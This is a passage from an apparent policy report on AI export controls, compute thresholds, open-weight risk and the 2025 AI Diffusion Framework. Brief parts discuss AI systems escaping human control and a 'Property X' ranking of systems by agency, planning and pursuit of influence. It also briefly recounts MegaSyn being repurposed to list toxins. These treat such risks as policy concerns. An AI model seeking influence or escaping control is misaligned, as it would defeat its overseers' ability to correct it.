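The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to a wider set of countries beyond China, including many in the Middle East and Central Asia, after BIS saw reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS would presume approval for most of these destinations, but it would presume refusal for Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, and for any company headquartered in one. It asked for comments on rented computing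 power and left it uncontrolled for the time being.

### Memory and the running of models

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, and training a model depends heavily on that speed. When a chip runs a finished language model, its calculating circuits can sit idle if memory is slow, because the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token.

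A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it from memory to produce each token. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, which limits the chip to about 57 tokens per second. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48. The H20 would need less than 0.0005 seconds for each token's calculations, roughly two operations per weight, so memory speed sets the limit. For a single user, the H20 would therefore be about a fifth faster than the H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high.

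The comparison changes when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them but does separate calculations for each. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. Each conversation also needs its own memory, however, which shifts the balance back towards the H20. The crossover point therefore depends on the model and the customers, and cannot be read from a single speed figure.

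Like MTOPS in the 1990s, the new measures did not account for memory speed. The 2022 connection test explicitly excluded traffic to and from working memory, and the 2023 formula did not include memory. This omission mattered more as developers built models that reason at length before answering.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists it under a new entry, 3A090.c, next to the limits on processors. The limit is again based on density, the memory's speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, and applies above 2. A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H100, delivers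 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, which gives a density of nearly 7.

The BIS rule was aimed at Chinese companies such as Huawei, which design their own AI processors and need to buy the memory separately. Almost all of that memory came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Chinese chip designers could no longer buy it freely. The limit didn't cover memory that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, so Chinese data centres could still buy the H20, which was good at running models because it came with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

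### The Netherlands and Japan

All these limits were based on the assumption that China could not easily make equivalent chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the controlled products as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not make. To keep China from making them, the 2022 package also restricted American chip-making equipment and required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain advanced Chinese chip factories. But some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries had kept selling them, American manufacturers would have lost customers with little effect on China. One commenter told BIS that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies.

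Countries usually agreed on common export limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The Biden administration instead negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the three reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch government had kept those machines out of China since 2019. From September 2023 it also required export licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation, and for some equipment that deposits thin layers on silicon. Japan's measures took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment, used for cleaning, deposition, etching, printing and inspection. Neither government named China as the target.

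The Dutch and Japanese controls were narrower than the American rules. They covered chipmaking machines but not AI chips, which the United States could control by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. Unlike the United States, neither country restricted what its citizens may do for Chinese chip factories. The Dutch also left out two somewhat older ASML machines that can still make advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of those machines to advanced Chinese plants, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over their licensing.

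Chinese factories used the nine to eleven months between the American limits and those of Japan and the Netherlands to buy equipment. BIS had foreseen this kind of buying when it refused to give notice of its own rule. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

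## Proposals for choosing which models to restrict, 2023 to 2026

The chip limits make it harder for Chinese companies to build models, but they don't restrict models that American companies have already trained. By 2023 officials and researchers were asking which of those models, if any, the government should restrict. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not restrict any models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a few days after the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in a rule on exporting model weights.

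Officials set the compute threshold above every known model, whereas a year earlier they had set the chip limit just below the best product on sale. The largest known model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary and points out that smaller models, trained on less data, can also be the first to reach a new capability. Most commercial developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot check whose models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models officials examine more closely. A rough proxy is much less of a problem in a rule that only triggers an examination than in one that forbids something.

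### When a restriction is worth its cost

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) considered when to restrict an AI capability, starting with a presumption against doing so. Societies mostly deal with crime after the fact, by limiting the damage and punishing the criminal, because by then the authorities know what the person did. A developer often can't tell whether someone asking a model for the best way to break into a network is a thief or the network's own security staff. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting a capability when later measures would not work well enough, the harm would be very large, and the restriction can reduce misuse without affecting much legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since defence is difficult and retaliation is dangerous.

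They call the balance between harm prevented and value lost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they express it as a product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (One sentence of the paper defines targetedness the other way up, but the formula only works in this form.)

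Suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses worth 10 each, and 10 misuses that each do 500 of harm. The value ratio is (10 ÷ 1,000) × (500 ÷ 10), or 0.5. The legitimate uses are worth twice the harm from the misuses, so withdrawing the model would be a mistake. The developer could install a filter that stops 80% of the misuses and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate uses. Blocked legitimate users lose the full value of their use, while half the blocked criminals find another way to do the harm. The targetedness ratio is (80 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ 1), or 8. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, because the filter prevents 2,000 of harm and loses 500 of legitimate value.

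Suppose someone then publishes an equally good open-weight model, and nine in ten of the blocked criminals switch to it. The same filter now prevents only 400 of harm but still costs 500, so the product falls to 0.8. The old dispute over foreign availability is about the same problem.

Anderljung and Hazell apply the framework qualitatively to three cases. One involves MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell propose keeping such programs on the developer's servers, filtering out the most toxic results, and approving exceptions for scientists working on antidotes. They expect controls on companies that synthesise chemicals to matter more, because a toxin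 must be made before it can harm anyone.

The other two cases are harmful images and fraudulent emails tailored to their victims. A filter for such emails would do badly because they read like marketing. Anderljung and Hazell prefer logging suspicious requests and investigating customers who make many of them. They also considered software that recognises AI-written text, but doubted that OpenAI's version was accurate enough. It caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of less than 3.

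The framework ranks restrictions by how much harm they prevent for each unit of value they destroy, which is the right criterion. But applying it requires counts of misuses and estimates of their harm, and a government usually has neither when a model is new. It also starts from a given capability, so officials cannot use it to predict which model will have that capability next.

### Open weights and marginal risk

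The missing numbers mattered when the government had to decide about open-weight models. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to report on these models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024, after a public consultation that drew 332 comments.

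According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA tried to separate the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights from the danger of AI in general. If criminals can get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, publication adds little risk. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the weights of models then available. It advised officials to gather evidence, with mandatory audits and disclosure if necessary, and to prepare responses in case the risk grew. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's reason for caution, that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

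Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss danger that builds up over a series of releases. Each new open-weight model may pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. Evidence that arrives after a model is published can only inform the decision about the next one.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

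Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a way to predict where a dangerous capability will appear. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing. The function *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, so a model's performance is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so both functions rise over time. This has two effects, which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe described for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so those already ahead reach higher levels.

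Image recognition shows how quickly costs can fall. Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, and the operations needed for 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a model costing $1,000 in 2017 would have cost about $6 in 2021. The actual price fell from over $1,000 to $5 over the same period.

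Pilz and colleagues then imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can reach a certain dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the large investor has much stronger models. Because the order is always the same, a government that can watch only a few developers should watch the biggest spenders, who will meet most new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues call the time before others catch up the critical period. The large investor may also be able to use its better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before criminals with weaker models can exploit them.

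Pilz and colleagues describe several ways reality differs from this picture. Leading developers raise their budgets faster than others and keep their improved methods secret, which lengthens the critical period. The period ends at once if the weights are published or stolen. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing has hardly improved them since. Even a large advantage may not help with defence, since a model that is very good at predicting proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model.

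Ranking developers by spending misses almost all specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of the threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order. MegaSyn, which designs drug molecules, needed only a laptop.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper

The access effect also weakens any fixed compute threshold over time. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, just enough to trigger the reporting rule, and better methods cut the compute needed by a constant factor each year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in later years.

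| Years later | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

If the computation needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the capability would take about 2.8 × 10^24. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold would cover the capability for about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. Both rates are near the bottom of the range that Barnett cites.

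A government could lower its threshold every year to keep covering models with the same capability, but it would then have to supervise many more developers. A forecast would help estimate how many.

### Absolute and relative floors in numbers

Kumar and Manning also forecast totals for each year before 2028. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that the share going to training models that developers release would be 40% at first and 30% later. In the years they extrapolated from, models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly 8 to 13 times as much computing power.

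| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Added during the year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| All models above 10^26 by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Added during the year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The yearly additions are approximate because they are differences between medians. Kumar and Manning's ranges for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 7 to 35 new models within a factor of ten of the largest. They tested the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside their range. But they had fitted it to data from the same years, so the test shows little about how well the method predicts.

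Kumar and Manning describe how a relative floor might work. At the start of each three-month period, officials would note the largest existing model, and the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. In 2025 this floor covered about twice as many new models as an absolute floor of 10^26 operations, because a tenth of the largest model's training compute was still well below that number. The two floors covered nearly the same number of models in 2026, and by 2028 the absolute floor would cover more than twice as many as the relative one. A regulator with a fixed staff would therefore prefer the relative floor.

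The relative floor keeps the workload steady by no longer covering older capabilities. In the median forecast, about three models pass 10^28 operations by the end of 2028, so a floor set at a tenth of the largest would be at least 10^27. The capability in the example above, which took 10^26 operations four years earlier, would then need only 1.2 × 10^24 if the requirement fell threefold each year. A floor of 10^27 would be about 800 times too high to cover a developer who wanted only that capability, and an absolute floor of 10^26 would be about 80 times too high.

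If officials instead lowered an end-of-2024 floor of 10^26 to keep up, they would have to set it at 1.1 × 10^25 by the end of 2026. It would then cover about 77 models rather than 24. Many of those would be older models that never reached the capability because their developers used less efficient methods, so officials would be supervising them unnecessarily.

### Adapting before the capability spreads

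In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why neither kind of floor solves the problem. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to building the most powerful systems has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on a few very large projects. A government that fears terrorists with engineered smallpox has a fixed-capability target. It has to keep a certain level of AI help out of their reach, and AI that can provide that help gets cheaper every year.

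Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons do depend on a scarce material, yet controlling them has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

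She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues that governments should use it to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer, she says, by temporarily delaying the release of open models and by testing early for capabilities that are about to appear. She values the existing lag of open models behind closed ones, which she puts at months or years, because it provides time to prepare.

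In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues divided such preparation into avoidance, which makes a harmful act harder or costlier to attempt, defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. In their example of fraudulent emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot such emails, and plant false documents among the real ones in case an attacker gets in. All three measures work whichever model the attacker uses, even if the government doesn't know the model exists.

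Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the changes too difficult, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Some people respond that the newest models can always protect against older ones. Toner thinks this may work in some cases, but a hospital with outdated software gains nothing from a model that finds the flaws unless someone installs the repairs. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger that advanced systems might escape human control.

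### Choosing users as well as models

A buffer helps defenders more if they get the capability first. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, calls this differential access. It recommends how AI developers should release cyber capabilities, which both attackers and defenders can use. Developers should open access to lower-risk capabilities widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, they should control distribution and give certain defenders priority. The strictest approach is "Deny by Default", under which developers should still favour defenders.

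In the invented table at the start, a developer might promote access to Cedar and Alder, which scored 20% and 35% on the hacking test, manage access to Birch, which scored 50%, and deny access by default to Dogwood, which scored 70%. It is too late to choose a level of access for Elm, which scored 45%.

An American executive order of June 2026 also set its minimum threshold by cyber capability. But differential access also depends on identifying defenders. Large banks and power companies are easy to identify, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software from home, or a foreign hospital, may have more trouble proving who they are. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* considered how governments could help. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026,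 proposed a federal strategy to get the best affordable models to government agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It also called for standards and systems to turn that access into repaired software, since access alone would not be enough.

### Keeping the option of restraint

The danger that Toner set aside comes from what a system does by itself, so it calls for a different ranking. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) propose ranking systems by a cluster of traits they call "Property X": acting as an agent, planning far ahead, and understanding how to gain and use influence. They would use signs of high capability to find candidates, then test those for the traits. Only systems high in both capability and Property X would warrant limits, which would leave most useful AI unrestricted.

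They rated AlphaFold "none/low", ChatGPT "low/medium", and Gato, a single DeepMind model trained on many different tasks, "high". This approach misses some risks, since a protein model with no plans of its own may still help someone make a weapon. They admit that nobody has an agreed definition or test for the property. They expect experts to agree when rating systems, but offer only their own ratings as an illustration.

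Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would make it impossible for governments to stop the training of dangerous systems if they one day wanted to. His proposed regime would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let countries inspect one another. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research could allow dangerous systems to be trained below the threshold.

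The research restriction is the most drastic part, and the arithmetic shows why he includes it. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations. In just under five years at the threefold rate, or about three at the sixfold rate, that would be enough to produce a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. Real chips run below full speed, which would add some months. Inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in an office.

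Barnett ranks threats to the regime by whether a government could undo them. He thinks evasion of chip monitoring and a country's refusal to accept inspection could be reversed. Chips that have spread to many owners would be difficult to recollect. Progress in training methods, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. A developer cannot prove that it has deleted such a model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. This suggests that governments should first restrict whatever cannot be undone. For now, he recommends tracking existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

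Barnett and Toner agree that a given capability will keep getting cheaper. Toner concludes that governments should focus on preparing for its arrival, while Barnett wants them to be able to slow the research that makes it cheaper. Their disagreement is about the harm it could do. If societies can adapt to that harm, as they have to most dangerous technologies, controlling research looks far too burdensome, but if a single dangerous system could do irreparable damage, preparation may not be enough.

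Barnett describes the cost of his present recommendations as relatively small but gives no estimate, and buyers who would lose the option to own chips might disagree. His rule also includes no number that officials could put in a regulation. He says nobody knows how far chips can spread before control becomes impossible, or how to measure whether a system is dangerous enough to count. He recommends acting early for that reason, but an official could use the same uncertainty to justify almost any floor.

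## The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips to every country. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also put model weights under export control for the first time and included exceptions that would have let many sales go ahead without a licence. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 BIS began withdrawing the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Because companies never had to comply, claims about the rule's effects are forecasts.

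The earlier limits kept even small numbers of chips from China. By 2025 officials also worried about large numbers of chips in other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying through foreign subsidiaries and a big enough cluster anywhere could train a leading model. But BIS accepted that American companies would need to build some clusters abroad, and that foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss. So it ranked buyers by where they were based, how much computing power they wanted and how well they would guard it.

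### Three groups of countries

The trusted group had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy any number of chips without a licence if they signed a one-time promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models.

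China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 stayed under the existing presumption of refusal. The remaining countries were in a middle group of about 120, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Yemen and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

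For the trusted group, BIS required that a country's government have measures against diversion (the onward shipment of goods to a forbidden buyer) and that its companies be likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. BIS did not publish how any country scored. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), infers that being a military ally was not enough and that American officials also wanted partners with export enforcement like their own. This would explain why the group left out Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

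The exception for trusted countries depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Polish company with a data centre in Germany could not use it, and neither could the German subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The 1996 computer rules also used tiers, but they limited the speed of each machine, which buyers could get around by linking machines into clusters. The 2025 rule added up the TPP (chip speed times bit length) of all the controlled chips a buyer or country received, so splitting an order for H100s into smaller ones would not have changed the total.

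### How a middle-group country could get chips

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for each country, 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 |
| Approved national company, early 2025 | 633 million in each country | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, late 2025 | 1,582.5 million in each country | 100,000 |
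| Approved national company, late 2026 | 4,272.75 million in each country | 270,000 |
| Approved national company, 2027 | 5,064 million in each country | 320,000 |
| Approved company from the trusted group | 7% of its own computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It only had to sign a statement, which the seller passed on to BIS. At full speed, that many chips would take nearly two years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS associated with the next generation of models, so a single university or hospital posed little risk. The exemption was vulnerable because BIS relied on buyers to report honestly who owned them and how much they had already bought. Thirty secretly connected buyers could have imported more in one year than their country's allowance for three years.

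BIS would presume approval for larger orders under an ordinary licence until the country reached its cap, then refuse further orders. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap doubled. The rule required a real purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to a year, which would have made it harder for a seller to reserve part of a country's cap without a customer.

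A company from the middle group could also apply to become a "national validated end user". Its limit was separate from the national cap and applied to each company in each country, so two approved companies in one country could have held 540,000 H100s by late 2026, more than ten times the national cap. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. That makes them a relative floor, but BIS fixed the path three years ahead instead of measuring the frontier as it moved. The limit grows 2.7-fold during 2026 and by less than a fifth in 2027. (The limits are also round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.)

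Companies from the trusted group could apply for a "universal" status that covered data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the trusted group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 250,000 outside the trusted group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. A smaller cloud company with 50,000 H100s could have placed only 3,500 in one such country. According to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the trusted group, so the industry as a whole already met both minimums.

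### What one cap would buy

The national cap of 790 million TPP divided by the H100's 15,824 gives 49,924 chips. (CSIS rates the chip slightly higher and gets 49,901.) Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. Newer chips are faster, so the same allowance buys fewer of them:

| Chip | TPP | 790 million ÷ TPP | CSIS, starting from 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 49,924 | 50,000 |
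| B200 | About 36,000 | 21,944 | 21,988 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 13,167 | 13,193 |

The TPP figures for the two newer chips are inferred from CSIS's conversion. Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, CSIS calculates that the cap would allow only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. It concludes that caps that look generous soon become restrictive.

A country could buy fewer GB300s than H100s under the cap, but 13,167 GB300s add up to the same TPP as 49,924 H100s, so it would lose no computing power by waiting for the newer chip. It would, however, fall behind those whose allowances were growing. At the start of 2025 the national cap was larger than the limit for a single approved company, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that limit.

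The cap was also less strict than it looked. A single cluster built with a country's entire allowance could have performed 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed, or ten weeks at a third of full speed. The cap would have kept a country's developers behind the frontier only if several buyers split the allowance, or if the leading developers moved well past 10^26. The second was plausible because BIS expected clusters to grow quickly.

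### Duties for data centres

A company that wanted approved status had to accept 19 sets of conditions. For example, server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An independent assessor also had to certify the company's computer security every year against a demanding federal standard.

The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of China or another embargoed country. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. CSIS expected this to be expensive in the middle group, where many data centres had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap.

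The company had to report twice a year how many controlled chips it had and where. Applicants from the middle group also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close.

The strictest conditions protected model weights. Operators had to keep the weights of the largest models on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If the permitted rate would let someone copy the weights out in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow service, such as answering customers' questions. For weights of one terabyte, that threshold was about 63 kilobytes per second.

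Approved companies could not train a model above the threshold for weight controls outside the trusted group of countries, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside the group. They could run finished models for customers in the middle group. BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions to its paperwork, but did not estimate what data centres would have to spend on security.

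### The control on model weights

The new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures in future. It said that controlling models below 10^26 would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It also said that government experts expected models at 10^26 to make dangerous activities considerably easier. These reasons resemble the two bounds that Goodman and colleagues had used for computers in 1995, except that BIS put both bounds at the same number and published no evidence for the second.

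**Counting the operations.** For a simple network with *N* weights, the rule counts 2*N* operations to process one piece of training data and 4*N* to adjust the weights afterwards. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

A model of this kind with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. Later training also counts. If more than 10% of the operations use unpublished data written by a single model, the developer must add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations that trained it. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, and a fifth of them use answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The total is at least 2.4 × 10^26, so the new model needs a licence. This rule stops companies from using distillation to stay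 under the floor, provided they count honestly.

The control applied only to closed weights, not to weights that anyone could download. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for now the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. As a result, a developer could lawfully post a model for anyone to copy, including Chinese companies, but would probably have been refused permission to send the same weights privately to a bank in Warsaw.

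Companies from the trusted group could hold controlled weights in any country outside the embargoed group, if the facility met the security conditions. For companies from everywhere else, BIS would presume refusal. It wanted to examine each case because a single stolen copy would defeat the control. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. An exception to the deemed-export rules let permanent employees of trusted-group companies work with the weights whatever their nationality. The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a customer in Delhi could still use an American model over the internet.

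If a company fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the result private, the rule did not control that copy unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the original training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, but the control-list entry gives 2.5 × 10^25.) The quarter was the higher limit for models originally trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could therefore add 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 4 × 10^25, or 5 × 10^25 to one trained with 2 × 10^26.

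### How the floor rises without a new rule

BIS also exempted closed models no stronger than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. It defined this exemption in terms of training compute. Let *E* be the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matches the best open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer than *E* operations needs no licence, so the effective licensing threshold is 10^26 or *E*, whichever is larger. *E* should not go down when training methods improve, so that exporters can rely on it.

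In this invented sequence, Fir, Hazel and Larch are open-weight models. Spruce and Yew are closed models, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations.

| Event | *E* | Floor | Spruce | Yew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule starts | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Licence | Licence |
| Fir published | 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Licence | Licence |
| Hazel published | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Free | Licence |
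| New methods halve the compute needed to match Hazel | Stays at 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Free | Licence |
| Larch published | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Free | Free |

Fir is too weak to change anything. Hazel ends the control on Spruce, and Larch ends the control on Yew, without any official amending the rule. It doesn't matter who publishes the open models, so a Chinese company could end the American control on Yew by publishing Larch.

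Officials would not have had to raise this floor themselves, as they did with the computer limits of the 1990s. But the exemption compares models only by the number of operations used to train them. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more out of the same computing power. If Spruce's developer had methods twice as efficient as the published ones, Spruce would perform like a model trained with 2.4 × 10^26 operations. It would be much stronger than Hazel, yet its weights could still be exported without a licence. Conversely, an inefficiently trained closed model may need a licence even though it scores below a model that anyone can download.

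The benchmarks were to be general, so a specialised model could also fall outside the controls. Dogwood, the strong hacking model in the invented table at the start, took only 3 × 10^25 operations to train and would not have needed a licence.

### Companies and middle-group governments

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it came out, complaining among other things that it covered chips already common in gaming computers. That complaint was weak, because the rule let sellers ship chips without a licence to any country outside the embargoed group if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia had more reason to object to the caps on its data-centre chips.

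The cloud companies disagreed about the rule. Microsoft said it could meet the security standards, and in February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the caps on the middle group of countries but keep the security conditions. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit, and one of its executives published three posts against the rule between December and February. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, headlined its article "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower limit on small orders.

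According to CSIS, Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data centres used about 100 megawatts in 2023, and forecasters expected about 3,500 by 2027, which would have made it one of the largest data-centre locations in the world. But much of that growth came from Chinese customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity by 2027. Malaysia is therefore the strongest example for both sides of the debate over the caps, which would have hurt a friendly country's industry, but one that was renting computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

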